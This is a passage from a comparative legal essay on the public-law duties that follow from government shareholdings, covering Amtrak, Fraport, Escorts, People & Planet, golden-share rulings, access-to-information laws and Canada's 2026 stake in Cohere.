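Twenty years later, in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), the government itself argued that Amtrak was governmental. A 2008 law told Amtrak and a federal rail regulator to write performance standards together, including limits on the delays that freight railways cause to Amtrak trains. The freight companies argued that Congress could not give a private company regulatory power. The Supreme Court held that Amtrak was a governmental entity for this purpose as well, and that "the practical reality of federal control and supervision" counted for more than Congress's disclaimer.

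The justices relied on more facts than the test in *Lebron* requires. The transportation secretary held all of Amtrak's preferred stock and most of its common stock. The president appointed most of the board with the Senate's approval, and executive branch lawyers believed he could dismiss those members at will. Congress required Amtrak to run particular routes and had given it more than $41 billion in subsidies over 43 years. Amtrak also had to send annual reports to Congress, maintain an inspector general and, in any year it received a subsidy, comply with the Freedom of Information Act. The justices cited these duties as evidence that treating Amtrak as governmental would not give power to "an unaccountable actor". Most of these duties come from statutes that name Amtrak or cover bodies like it, so they would not automatically apply to a company just because the government bought its shares.

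Amtrak and the regulator published draft standards for comment in 2009 and issued the final version 14 months later. On remand, a federal appeals court held in 2016 that the arrangement violated due process because it let a company with its own economic interests regulate its competitors. That reasoning could matter again if a government used a part-owned company to set standards for the rest of its industry.

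### A tenth, a temporary majority, the whole company

Intel clearly fails the *Lebron* test despite the government's 10 per cent stake, because it is an ordinary Delaware corporation and the government has no seat on its board. A few seats would not change the result. Scalia contrasted Amtrak with Comsat, a satellite company that Congress sponsored in 1962, where the president appointed only three of 15 directors and private shareholders controlled the board. A frontier AI developer would also fail the test if the government bought a tenth of its shares and appointed one director.

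A single decision by a private company can still count as the government's own. O'Connor's dissent describes the usual standard, under which the government must have "affirmatively influenced or coerced" the company to take the action. US Steel's reversal at Granite City, after the commerce secretary reportedly threatened to use the golden share, could meet that standard. A challenger would also have to show that the decision violated their constitutional rights, and workers who kept their plant would have little reason to sue. The rule would be more useful to, for example, an employee dismissed for criticising the president after an official demanded the dismissal.

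A majority stake raises harder questions. Scalia distinguished Amtrak from a company under the government's "temporary control", such as a private corporation whose shares come into federal ownership. The rescues of 2008 and 2009 fit that example. *The Shareholder President*, by the law lecturer Matthew Strada, puts the government's holdings at 77.9 per cent of the voting stock of the insurer AIG, 56 per cent of the car lender GMAC, and 79.9 per cent of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The government meant all of these holdings to be temporary.

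Control that courts treat as temporary can last for years. The government took control of Fannie Mae in September 2008, and in *Herron v. Fannie Mae* (2017) a federal appeals court held that the company was not a government actor because the government's control was not permanent. Strada points out that the Intel deal has no exit date. That makes no difference to Intel's status while the stake is 9.9 per cent, but an open-ended majority stake would raise a new question. The company would still not have been created by a special law, and a court would have to decide how much that matters if the control never ends. The "practical reality" language of 2015 would help someone who sued such a company.

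Whether a wholly owned company counts as part of the government depends on how the government got it. If Congress creates the company, sets its public purpose and lets the president appoint the board, it is part of the government. If an agency buys an existing company outright, the 1945 Act may require a specific law first. The Panama Railroad is an old example of an existing company that the government came to own. New York chartered it in 1849, the United States became its sole shareholder early in the twentieth century, and the secretary of war elected all 13 directors. A court today would probably treat such a company as governmental, although it fits the words "creates a corporation by special law" badly.

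Even here, constitutional status would not make public comment mandatory. The 1947 Manual assumes that a government corporation such as the TVA can be an agency that issues rules, but it exempts the corporation's rules about its own property.

### Germany and India

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set a broader rule in its *Fraport* judgment of February 2011. In 2003 Fraport, which runs Frankfurt airport, banned a woman from protesting there without permission after she and other activists had handed out leaflets against a deportation. The state of Hesse, the city of Frankfurt and the federal government together owned about 70 per cent of Fraport at the time, and private investors owned the rest. The court held that the ban violated the woman's freedoms of expression and assembly.

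Under *Fraport*, fundamental rights bind a company directly when public owners control it, which is normally the case when they hold more than half the shares. The judges rejected binding only the public shareholders because German company law limits how far shareholders can direct a company's management. They reasoned that private investors have little cause for complaint, since they chose to invest in a company with public owners. One judge dissented, partly because the public shares belonged to separate bodies that had not committed to acting together.

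The German rule doesn't depend on a special law or permanent control. With the government holding 77.9 per cent, AIG would have been bound by fundamental rights from the start, while Intel, at 9.9 per cent, would not. The rule is also easier to apply than the American test, since it only requires adding up the shares. But like the American test, it concerns rights, not administrative procedure. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act covers authorities' acts under public law, and voting shares is normally a private-law act.

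Indian courts look at government control more than share ownership. Article 12 of the Constitution makes fundamental rights binding on "other authorities" under government control, and the Supreme Court has read this to include a company that is an "instrumentality" of the state. In *Ajay Hasia v. Khalid Mujib* (1981), it listed factors such as whether the state owns all the shares, funds almost all expenses, protects the company's monopoly, and has "deep and pervasive" control. A larger bench held in *Pradeep Kumar Biswas* (2002) that these factors are not a rigid checklist, and that ordinary regulation does not make a body part of the state.

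For companies that qualify, the duty also covers business dealings. In *Ramana Dayaram Shetty* (1979), a case about a contract to run a restaurant and snack bars at Bombay airport, the Court held that a state airport authority could not arbitrarily ignore the conditions in its own call for bids. This comes close to a duty to act reasonably in commerce, which American administrative law does not impose on Amtrak.

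However, the Indian Supreme Court has been much easier on the state as a shareholder. In the 1980s the Life Insurance Corporation, a state-owned insurer, called a shareholders' meeting to replace several directors of Escorts, a private engineering company. Escorts argued that a state body had to justify such a step. In *Life Insurance Corporation v. Escorts* (1986), the court held that a state that buys shares acts as an ordinary shareholder and need not give reasons for trying to change the management. The Indian state may therefore have less to justify when it tries to remove a private company's directors than when one of its own companies chooses a snack bar operator.

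### Duties by kind of holding

The table shows the usual position for each kind of holding, leaving out duties under company and securities law. The middle column covers the government's own decisions about the shares or the company's property.

| Holding | Must officials use notice and comment? | Do constitutional rights bind the company? | Other public duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| US minority stake (Intel) | No, because of the exemption for property and contracts | No, except for decisions that the government coerces | None for the company from the stake alone |
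| US golden share in the president's hands (US Steel) | No, because the president is not an agency | No, with the same exception | None under the APA while the president decides |
| US temporary majority (AIG after 2008) | No, because of the exemption | Probably not | Specific authority from Congress if the company is to act as an agency |
| US company created by Congress, with permanent control of the board (Amtrak) | No, if its founding law declares that it is not an agency | Yes | For Amtrak, audits, annual reports and an inspector general |
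| US wholly owned government corporation (TVA) | Not for its own property, loans and contracts | Yes | Audits, and a budget that goes to Congress |
| German company with more than half its shares in public hands (Fraport) | No general duty when officials vote the shares | Yes | The company must justify any limits it places on fundamental rights |
| Indian company under deep and pervasive state control | No general duty, and no duty to give reasons for a shareholder vote | Yes | The company must not act arbitrarily, even in awarding contracts |

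## Can a court review how a government uses its shares?

Courts can sometimes review how a government uses its shares, but challengers rarely win. Under India's *Escorts* ruling, the state can vote its shares without giving reasons. English and New Zealand courts accept that public law applies to state ownership, but they give governments so much discretion that most claims fail. In the United States, most challenges would probably end before a judge considered whether the decision was reasonable. European Union law is stricter, but mainly on special rights such as golden shares. In 2002 the EU's highest court struck down a French veto that had no clear criteria but upheld a Belgian one that set deadlines, required written reasons and could be challenged in court.

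### India: a shareholder like any other

The dispute behind *Life Insurance Corporation v. Escorts* began when 13 companies linked to Swaraj Paul, a British businessman of Indian origin, bought shares in Escorts under a scheme to attract foreign currency from Indians abroad. Escorts refused to register the purchases, and in December 1983 it sued the government and the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, arguing that the official permission for them was unlawful. About six weeks later the Life Insurance Corporation called a shareholders' meeting to replace nine of Escorts's part-time directors. The corporation owned 30 per cent of Escorts, and together with other financial institutions it held about 52 per cent.

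The Bombay High Court quashed the notice of the meeting as arbitrary and in bad faith, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in December 1985. Justice Reddy (1985), in *Life Insurance Corporation Of India vs Escorts Ltd. & Ors*, wrote that any shareholder with enough shares may call a meeting to remove directors without giving reasons, and that courts cannot review the reasons. Escorts had argued that the corporation was an arm of the state, so the constitutional guarantee of equality barred it from acting arbitrarily. Reddy agreed that the state must have a reason for everything it does, but not that it must explain everything it does to a judge. He wrote that courts review what the state does under public law, but normally not what it does under private law. He admitted that nobody can draw that line precisely, but he reasoned that a state that buys shares "dons the robes of a shareholder"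 and so acts under private law.

The judges examined the corporation's motives anyway and found them reasonable. Escorts's managing director, Har Prasad Nanda, had kept the lawsuit secret from the institutions that owned most of the company. He had also proposed an issue of shares and debentures that would have cut their combined holding from 51.62 to 31.21 per cent and cost them around 100 million rupees. Since the judges considered the allegation of bad faith in detail, a court might still consider a challenge backed by better evidence.

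The institutions wanted new directors because they hoped a new board would reconsider the lawsuit against the government. Reddy saw this as owners trying to avoid expensive litigation, and a private majority might well have wanted the same. But a private majority would have no connection with the defendant. A state that can vote out directors who sue it can also escape review of its regulatory decisions, and the comparison with an ordinary shareholder leaves this out.

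The court was much more demanding of the state as a regulator. In the same judgment, it told the Reserve Bank to investigate Paul's purchases within three months and decide again whether to permit them, because the commercial bank that was supposed to monitor them had failed to do so.

### England: public law applies, but loosely

In England, public law applies when the government sets a policy for its shares. After the rescue of Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) in 2008, the Treasury owned 70 per cent of the bank through a company, UK Financial Investments (UKFI). The Treasury's policy was that UKFI should manage the shares commercially and stay out of individual lending decisions. People & Planet, a campaign group, wanted UKFI to press RBS to stop financing businesses that harmed the climate or human rights. It asked the High Court for permission to challenge the policy, a stage at which judges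 filter out claims with no arguable case.

In *People and Planet v HM Treasury* (2009), the judge, Sales, accepted that the Treasury had to follow public law principles, which is more than the Indian court required. But no statute set out what the Treasury should consider. It was using the Crown's common law powers as the legal person that owned UKFI, so Sales gave it "a very wide discretion" over which factors to take into account.

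The group's best argument relied on the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to assessing new policies. No law required a Green Book assessment, but the Treasury had agreed to do one, and Sales thought it arguable that the Treasury then had to do it properly. Officials had adopted the commercial approach in March 2009 and assessed it in July. They acknowledged that pushing the banks on climate could make "a limited contribution", then gave seven reasons against it, including that it could damage investor confidence, that it would affect only two banks, and that direct regulation would work better. Sales found no arguable error and refused permission.

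People & Planet had objected that it made little sense for the government to cite regulation as the better option when it had no plans to regulate bank lending in this way. Sales replied that the Treasury could leave regulation, a large topic, for another day. This is legally sound, since judges do not choose between policies, but it let the government decline to use its shares on the grounds that a rule would be better, without proposing one.

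Officials had also warned that a more interventionist policy would interfere with the duty of RBS's directors to promote the company's success for all its shareholders, and that minority shareholders might sue. Sales agreed that this was a good reason for restraint, but he did not think company law absolutely barred the government from trying.

The campaigners decided to appeal, according to Platform's *High Court decision* (2009), a press release from one of the groups behind the case. Although they lost, a judge had read the government's reasons and tested them against an objection, which Escorts did not get. He could do so only because the Treasury had written the assessment, which it had no legal duty to do. A single vote at a shareholders' meeting would probably leave a judge much less to read.

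### New Zealand: review without much prospect of success

New Zealand's leading case concerns a decision by a state-owned company, while the other two concern the state's own use of its shares. Government ministers owned the shares of the Electricity Corporation of New Zealand, which sold bulk power to Mercury Energy, the supplier to about 583,000 customers in Auckland. In March 1992 the corporation gave Mercury a year's notice that it would end their contract. Mercury claimed breach of contract and also asked for judicial review, alleging that the corporation had abused its monopoly position.

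In *Mercury Energy Ltd v. Electricity Corporation Of New Zealand Ltd* (Templeman, 1994), the Privy Council, a London court that was then New Zealand's highest court of appeal, held that courts could in principle review the state company's decisions. New Zealand's Court of Appeal had treated the decision in dispute as an ordinary commercial one, not subject to judicial review. Templeman held that the company was a public body because its shareholders were ministers answerable to parliament and it could harm people who had no other remedy. But he thought a court was unlikely ever to review a state company's commercial contract "in the absence of fraud, corruption or bad faith".

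Mercury lost because it had not alleged any facts to support its claim of improper motives. It is reasonable to require such facts from a large company with good lawyers, but most outsiders would find them harder to provide. The evidence of why a state owner acted is usually in the owner's files, and a claimant needs some of it before the case can begin.

Templeman relied on politics for the remaining accountability. If prices rose too high, ministers could punish the directors, parliament could punish the ministers, and voters could punish parliament. New Zealand law supported this by requiring the company to give its ministers an annual statement of its intentions, which went before parliament. The argument is weaker for an owner that publishes nothing about how it uses its power.

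### The United States: obstacles before the merits

A challenger in the United States would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which provides for review of "final agency action". In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) the Supreme Court defined this as an action that completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. If the Commerce Department refused in writing to let US Steel close a plant, the refusal would probably qualify, because US Steel's charter makes a closure without consent void. A telephone warning like the one Lutnick reportedly gave about Granite City is harder to challenge, because an official can say the department had not decided anything yet.

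A government's failure to respond is even harder to challenge in court. Under *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), a court can order an agency to act only if the law requires it to take a specific step. Unless the golden share counts as a licence, no obvious law requires officials to answer US Steel.

The Act does not apply while the president holds the veto personally, because he is not an agency. A challenger could still argue that an official had acted entirely outside the law, but the Supreme Court said in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that such claims rarely succeed.

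The Act also excludes from review decisions that the law leaves to an agency's discretion, which the Supreme Court has described as cases where a judge has "no law to apply". Commerce could make this argument about Intel, because the law behind the purchase lets it make deals on whatever terms it thinks appropriate. The argument is particularly strong when an agency has done nothing. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Food and Drug Administration refused a request from prisoners facing execution to act against the use of unapproved drug combinations in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce the law. An official who leaves a golden share unused could claim the same protection.

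But the Court has read this exclusion narrowly. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), it reviewed the commerce secretary's decision to add a citizenship question to the census, although the law gave him broad discretion. It sent the matter back because his stated reason was contrived. A challenger to the Intel deal could argue that the CHIPS Act also gives judges a standard to apply, since Congress passed it to get factories built.

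Standing is probably the largest obstacle for anyone outside the company. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs with a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy, a test that the Supreme Court set out in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). It would sort the people affected by an ownership decision roughly as follows:

- The company itself could sue if officials blocked a closure, because it would lose money.
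- A competitor might be able to sue if it could show that the decision cost it business.
- Other shareholders usually lose only because the company does, and that claim belongs to the company, though dilution of their shares may be different.
- A worker who lost a job because officials did not use a veto would have to show that the government caused the loss, when the company made the decision.
- Members of the public who fear a dangerous product have the weakest claim, because everyone shares the fear and courts usually leave such complaints to elected politicians.

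The Supreme Court applied this test strictly in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), when it unanimously held that doctors who did not prescribe an abortion drug lacked standing to challenge looser rules on it. An American court would probably have dismissed People & Planet's case for the same reason. In England, Sales considered the group's arguments without asking whether RBS's lending had injured it.

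A company that objects to its shareholder agreement has standing but may have to sue in a different court. Congress sends most contract claims against the federal government to the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money and usually cannot order an agency to change its conduct. In April 2025 the Supreme Court relied on this division of cases between courts when it let the Education Department keep withholding teacher-training grants while a lawsuit continued.

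### Laws that bar review

Congress can also bar review, as it partly did in section 721 of the Defense Production Act, the law behind the US Steel golden share. Under that section, courts may not review the president's action to suspend or prohibit a foreign takeover, or his finding that the takeover threatens national security. The leading case on the scope of this bar involved wind turbines.

In March 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon. One site was inside restricted Navy airspace and the other three were within seven miles of it. CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop building, and in September President Obama ordered it to sell. Neither disclosed to Ralls the evidence against it. The government later conceded in court that other foreign-owned turbines were near the same airspace.

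In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the government argued that section 721 barred the whole case, including any complaint about what the president had chosen to tell Ralls. It also argued that Congress meant to supervise these decisions itself, through reports from the executive. Judge Henderson, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected both arguments. A law bars constitutional claims only if there is clear and convincing evidence that Congress intended it to, and a yearly report after the event did not show that Congress meant to replace the courts. Section 721 barred review of the president's final decision but not of the process that led to it. The court sent the case back so that Ralls could see the unclassified evidence and try to rebut it, as the law firm Wiley Rein explained in a client alert. The parties settled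 in 2015.

This was a narrow victory. Even if Ralls had rebutted every piece of evidence, the president could still have issued the same order without any court reviewing whether the turbines were a threat. The trial judge also held that section 721 barred Ralls's claim of unequal treatment, and Ralls did not appeal that ruling.

*White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, the *Harvard Law Review* comment that defends the golden share, uses *Ralls* to argue that a legal challenge to the share would probably fail. According to the comment, section 721 does not stop courts from reviewing the terms of a CFIUS agreement. The agreement must resolve the national security concern, but the executive defines that concern, so nearly any term would meet the requirement. Constitutional claims remain possible, although the comment finds no sign that the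 share's terms violate US Steel's rights. A footnote adds that the company's officers or employees might have their own claims.

The comment is persuasive about how the government obtained the share, but using it raises a different problem. An official who refuses to let a plant close is not suspending or prohibiting a foreign takeover, so section 721's bar on judicial review does not clearly cover the refusal. US Steel could argue that it lost control of its property without a fair process. The government would answer that the company had accepted the veto in its own charter. The trial judge in *Ralls* accepted a similar argument, that Ralls had bought the wind farms knowing the president might object, but the appeals court reversed. Unlike US Steel, however, Ralls had never agreed to a veto.

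Congress wrote a broader bar on court review for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In 2008 their new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, became their conservator, meaning that it ran them in place of their directors. The Treasury promised them money in exchange for preferred stock and warrants to buy most of their common stock. In 2012 the agency and the Treasury changed the terms so that nearly all the companies' profits went to the Treasury, and investors sued.

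The 2008 law forbids courts to "restrain or affect" the agency's use of its powers as conservator. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) the Supreme Court held that this blocked the investors' claim that the agency had exceeded those powers. A conservator normally has to protect the company, but Congress had allowed this one to act in its own interests as well, which the Court took to include the public's. As in *Ralls*, a constitutional claim survived. The Court agreed with the investors that Congress had unconstitutionally limited the president's power to dismiss the agency's director, and it sent the case back to decide whether this entitled them to any remedy. Their claims for damages went ahead separately.

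The bar protected the Treasury as well as the agency. In *Perry Capital v. Mnuchin* (2017), a federal appeals court dismissed claims that the Treasury broke the law by agreeing to the new terms, because an order against the Treasury would also have affected the conservator. A law that Congress wrote to let a regulator act quickly in a crisis therefore also kept courts from reviewing a deal the state made four years later as an investor.

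### The European Union: vetoes that need criteria

EU law on state shareholding focuses on investors. The EU treaties prohibit restrictions on capital movements between member states, and a government veto over a company can deter foreign buyers. From the late 1990s the European Commission, the EU's executive, took several governments to court over golden shares they had kept in privatised companies.

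France had kept a golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. Any investor needed the government's prior approval to hold more than a tenth, a fifth or a third of the votes, and the share also covered sales of most of the assets in four subsidiaries, according to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale (2002). The European Court of Justice ruled against France in June 2002. Its main objection, according to the news service Agence Europe, was that the minister had so much discretion that investors could not know the criteria for approval.

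Belgium won its case on the same day. It had golden shares in two gas companies, one of which owned the country's main pipelines. According to the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Commission v Belgium* (2002), the company had to notify the energy minister before it sold, mortgaged or changed the use of its pipelines, and the minister had 21 days to object. Two government representatives also sat on the board without a vote. If they thought a board decision went against energy policy, they had four working days to ask the minister to annul it. The decision stood unless he did so within the next eight working days.

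The judges accepted that securing gas supplies was a legitimate aim and found that the veto went no further than necessary. The companies did not need permission in advance. The veto covered only strategic assets and related management decisions, and the minister could use it only when energy policy was at risk. He had to give formal reasons, and the company could appeal to the Conseil d'État, Belgium's highest administrative court.

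Belgium had not used these powers by September 1998, so the court was judging their design without a record of their use. It also relied on what the Belgian government told it about giving reasons for decisions and about judicial review. The Commission complained that going to court in Belgium was slow and costly, but it did not deny that the right existed. The ruling is therefore good evidence of how a lawful veto can be designed, but weaker evidence of how well one works.

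The European Court of Justice also rejected a general defence that would have appealed to Reddy. The EU treaty leaves each country's system of property ownership alone, but the judges held that governments cannot use this to justify restrictions based on their privileges as shareholders. But the two courts considered different powers. The Life Insurance Corporation used a right that every large shareholder in Escorts had, whereas no ordinary shareholder can veto the sale of a pipeline with a single share. The Indian reasoning therefore fits golden shares poorly, even if it is right about votes. *Turn of the Tide*, a scholarly commentary on the 2002 judgments, concluded that the court had severely cut back what member states could do on their own.

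### Building a veto that a court can review

Belgium's veto and the veto over US Steel both let officials overrule a company on a few named subjects, but they differ in almost every way that matters to a judge.

| | Belgian gas companies | US Steel |
|---|---|---|
| Where the veto comes from | Royal decrees | The company's charter and a confidential security agreement |
| Who holds it | The energy minister | Trump or his designee, and later two departments |
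| When the holder may use it | When a decision threatens energy policy | The published accounts mention no test |
| What happens if the holder does not respond | The company can go ahead | The company cannot act |
| Reasons | Formal and in writing | The published accounts mention no duty to give any |
| Court review | The Conseil d'État | Uncertain, and not under the APA while the president decides |

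The most useful difference may be what happens when an official does not reply. A Belgian minister who wants to stop a sale has to make a decision, which the company can challenge in court, whereas an American official can stop a closure by not replying. Requiring American officials to make a decision would not take a long procedure, since the Belgian minister had to finish within three weeks. The drawback is that a company can go ahead whenever an official misses the deadline, which is dangerous if nobody can undo the result. A short automatic delay that ends unless the government gives written reasons for extending it would reduce that risk.

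Congress could remove several of the American obstacles to review by writing the veto into a statute. If the statute gave the veto to a department instead of the president, the department's refusals could count as final agency action. A test in the statute, such as a threat to national security that the department must describe, would give judges some law to apply. A private contract can also include a test and a deadline, but it mostly gives rights to the people who signed it.

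Standing is harder to fix. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot let people sue in federal court if they have suffered no concrete harm, so a law letting anyone challenge a veto would not work. The European cases avoided this problem because they were brought by the Commission, a public body that can sue a member state without showing injury. It took Belgium to court over powers that Belgium had never used.

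Even the Belgian model covers only vetoes the government uses. The decrees allowed but did not require the minister to object, so someone who thought he should have stopped a sale would have had no written decision to challenge. They also did not cover an official who phones the company before it has notified anyone and persuades it to drop the plan.

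## What can the public find out?

Prime Minister Mark Carney announced Canada's investment in Cohere on October 29, 2026. The price, up to C$1.6 billion, is public, but the government has not said what share of the company it will own, what say it will have in running it, or what happens if Cohere breaks its promises. Freedom-of-information laws in Canada and several comparable countries cover the departments and state-owned companies that make these deals, but they exempt much of the commercial information in the files and usually leave out companies that the government only partly owns. Securities filings, auditors and parliamentary questions can each reveal some of the rest.

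### Canada's stake in Cohere

The Crown corporation behind the deal is the Canada Development Investment Corporation (CDEV), which dates from 1982. Cohere (2026) announced that the funding round would raise up to C$7 billion and value the company at C$35.7 billion. At that price, C$1.6 billion would buy about 4.5 per cent of Cohere, but this is an estimate because the government will pay in stages and has not published the terms of each stage.

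In return, Cohere promised at least 1,000 new technical jobs and C$1.7 billion of spending on computing infrastructure in Canada, both by 2030, according to the Prime Minister of Canada. It will also keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, but that commitment has no figure or deadline. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, told BetaKit that the payments depend on milestones and that "jobs and revenue targets are key", but he declined to share the commercial terms. Revenue targets give Cohere a reason to sell more AI sooner. Without the contract, outsiders can't check whether any safety condition counters that incentive.

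Solomon also said the deal gives Canadians "a seat at the table to control and build this technology" (BetaKit). He could have meant a board seat, a veto or no specific power.

Opposition MPs asked about the terms within days. Leslyn Lewis, the Conservative critic for AI, wanted to know how much of Cohere Canadians would own, what say they would have in its direction, and what would happen if someone bought the company or it missed its commitments. *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* (McIntyre, 2026) reported that CDEV declined to disclose the terms. Venture capitalists also asked about the milestones and the government's control rights, according to BetaKit's *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve*.

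The dispute then turned to conflicts of interest. On November 19 a parliamentary committee questioned Patrick Pichette, who had left Cohere's board in September when Carney chose him to lead a new agency that will modernise government technology. Pichette said he had known about the investment talks before he took the job (McIntyre, 2026, *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere*). He promised to leave decisions about Cohere to a colleague and to put his holdings in Inovia Capital, one of Cohere's investors, into a blind trust. The hearing revealed more about his investments than about the contract. Conservatives said they would ask the ethics committee to investigate, and Solomon replied that Pichette had complied with the Conflict of Interest Act (Western Standard, *Conservatives seek ethics probe over federal tech chief's stake*).

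The terms still seem to have been secret at the start of December, when the Conservative MP David Bexte complained in the House of Commons of "terms the government won't even disclose", as quoted in Juno News' *Carney's $1.6B Cohere deal sparks Liberal insider controversy*.

There are decent reasons for some of this secrecy. Private investors rarely publish their terms, and a government that plans more such stakes would weaken its position in the next negotiation if every company could read the last contract. That argument works well for prices and revenue targets, but it is weaker for the size of the stake and for any board seat or veto, which Canadians need to know about before they can hold the government responsible for using them. Lucy Hargreaves of the policy group Build Canada described the government as becoming "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator" of the same companies,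 and Soltys (2026) put that quotation to the minister in *Why Canada invested in Cohere*.

### What Canada's access law covers

Canada's *Access to Information Act* covers government departments, parent Crown corporations and any subsidiary that a Crown corporation wholly owns. CDEV has been subject to the Act since 2005, and anyone in Canada can request its records for a C$5 fee. If CDEV moved its Cohere shares into a wholly owned subsidiary, the Act would cover that subsidiary too. The Act doesn't cover Cohere, and wouldn't even if the government bought 90 per cent of the company.

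Several exemptions apply to CDEV's records. Section 18 lets CDEV withhold its own valuable commercial information, and information whose release could harm its competitive position or negotiations. Section 20 requires it to withhold a company's trade secrets and any confidential commercial information the company supplied. Canadian courts have generally held that negotiated contract terms are not "supplied" by either side, so Cohere couldn't block release of the whole agreement on that ground alone. CDEV could still rely on section 18, or argue that release would harm Cohere's competitive position.

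Section 20 also has an exception that lets an institution release a company's confidential information, though not its trade secrets, if the public interest in health, safety or the environment clearly outweighs the harm to the company. A request for the results of a dangerous-capability test would have a better chance under this exception than a request for the share price. The institution makes the initial decision, but a requester who disagrees can complain to the Information Commissioner, who has been able to order disclosure since 2019. Either side can then go to court.

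The advice behind the deal is probably harder to obtain than the deal itself. Section 21 lets institutions withhold advice and recommendations, and the Act excludes cabinet confidences for 20 years. Either provision could keep a researcher from learning whether officials warned against the investment.

CDEV closed 11 access to information requests in the year to March 2025, according to its *Access to Information Act Annual Report to Parliament* (2025). It released all the records in one case and some of them in six, and found no records in the other four. Its grounds for withholding records included sections 18, 20 and 21 of the Act. One request took more than a year, although CDEV counts all 11 as meeting the statutory deadline, which the Act lets institutions extend. These requests predate the Cohere deal and are too few to predict much about how CDEV would handle new ones.

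The government also has to publish less information proactively when it uses a Crown corporation. Departments must publish details of contracts worth more than C$10,000 and grants worth more than C$25,000, but CDEV reports that neither rule applies to it. A department must therefore disclose buying C$11,000 of software from Cohere, while CDEV can invest C$1.6 billion in the same company without an equivalent public listing. The government has been reviewing the Act since June 2025, according to the Office of the Information Commissioner's *2025-2026 Annual Report* (2026), and could close this gap as part of that review.

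### Part-owned companies in other countries

Britain's rule is much like Canada's. Its Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers companies that the public sector wholly owns, so a company with even one private shareholder normally falls outside it. After the bank rescues of 2008, the Act covered the Treasury and UKFI, the company that managed the government's shares, but not RBS, although the Treasury owned most of the bank. Ministers can choose to extend the Act to a private company that performs public functions.

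New Zealand's Official Information Act covers state-owned enterprises, including commercial ones. The Electricity Corporation that Mercury Energy sued in the 1990s had to answer requests under it. The government later split the corporation up, and in 2013 and 2014 it sold up to 49 per cent of three of the successor companies. Parliament removed those three from the Act as part of the sale, so customers lost a right to information about companies that the government still controlled as majority shareholder. The Act already let a company withhold information to protect its commercial position unless the public interest outweighed the harm. That addressed the fair concern about commercial plans in the usual defence of the change, which is that a listed company shouldn't have to answer requests that its private competitors can ignore.

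India's Right to Information Act 2005 covers any body that the government owns, controls or substantially finances. In *Thalappalam Service Co-operative Bank v. State of Kerala* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the control must be substantial, so ordinary regulation does not count. A majority holding in an AI developer would probably meet this test, but a minority stake usually would not.

In the United States, disclosure duties also depend on control. In 1974 Congress extended the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to any "Government controlled corporation". In *Rocap v. Indiek* (1976), a federal appeals court held that this included the mortgage company Freddie Mac as it then existed, because it had a federal charter, presidential appointees as directors, and close government supervision of its business, none of which Intel has.

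### Records that officials never collect

FOIA applies only to "agency records", so officials can keep a company's information from the public by not asking for it. The leading case, *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), concerned a long study of diabetes treatments. University researchers ran it with about $15 million in federal grants and reported that a common drug seemed to increase deaths from heart disease. The Food and Drug Administration relied on the findings when it proposed a warning label. Doctors who doubted the study asked the health department for the raw patient data.

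The department had a right to obtain the data from the researchers but had never done so. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that records don't become agency records until an agency creates or obtains them, even if the government funds and supervises the work and has a right to the records. It also held that FOIA does not oblige an agency to obtain them. In 1998 Congress partly reversed this result for research grants to universities and non-profit bodies, but this change does not cover companies in which the government owns shares.

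In *Judicial Watch v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2011), an appeals court applied this reasoning to companies under state control. Judicial Watch, a conservative campaign group, had asked the agency running Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for records of their political donations. Although the agency, as conservator, had legal custody of all the companies' documents, the court ruled against the group because nobody at the agency had read the documents or relied on them.

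Suppose a shareholder agreement lets the US government inspect an AI developer's safety tests. If officials never ask for the results, the public can't get them through FOIA. If officials read them on the company's computers and keep no copy, a court would have to decide whether the government had obtained them. A government that wanted to avoid awkward questions about a release would have an incentive to inspect less. A clause requiring the company to deliver its test results, instead of only allowing inspection, would remove much of that incentive.

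Indian law defines information to include material about a private body that a public authority can obtain under any other law, whether or not the authority has asked for it. But this definition might not cover material the authority can obtain only through a contract.

### Commercial secrets and the president's papers

Even when an agency has a record, FOIA lets it withhold confidential commercial information that it obtained from someone else. For decades, courts asked whether releasing the information would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Information now counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government provides an assurance that it will stay private. A government shareholder can easily include that assurance in the shareholder agreement.

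This exemption has two limits. A 2016 amendment to FOIA lets an agency withhold a record only if it can foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. The exemption also covers only information that came from outside the government. On this ground, the news organisation Bloomberg obtained records of the Federal Reserve's emergency loans during the financial crisis, after an appeals court held in 2010 that the Federal Reserve had not obtained the details of its own loans from the banks. By the same reasoning, officials could not treat the votes they cast at Intel, or a refusal they sent to US Steel, as the company's secret.

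Section 721 of the Defense Production Act exempts from FOIA the material that companies file in a CFIUS review, and the government would probably argue that this includes US Steel's confidential security agreement. As long as Trump holds the veto himself, his own papers about it are also outside FOIA. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can't request such papers until five years after a president leaves office, and he can restrict some of them for longer. Emails inside the Commerce Department about Granite City would be easier to request, unless the department argued that its officials had written them for the president. No court appears to have ruled on a request for either the Intel or the US Steel agreement.

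### What company filings add

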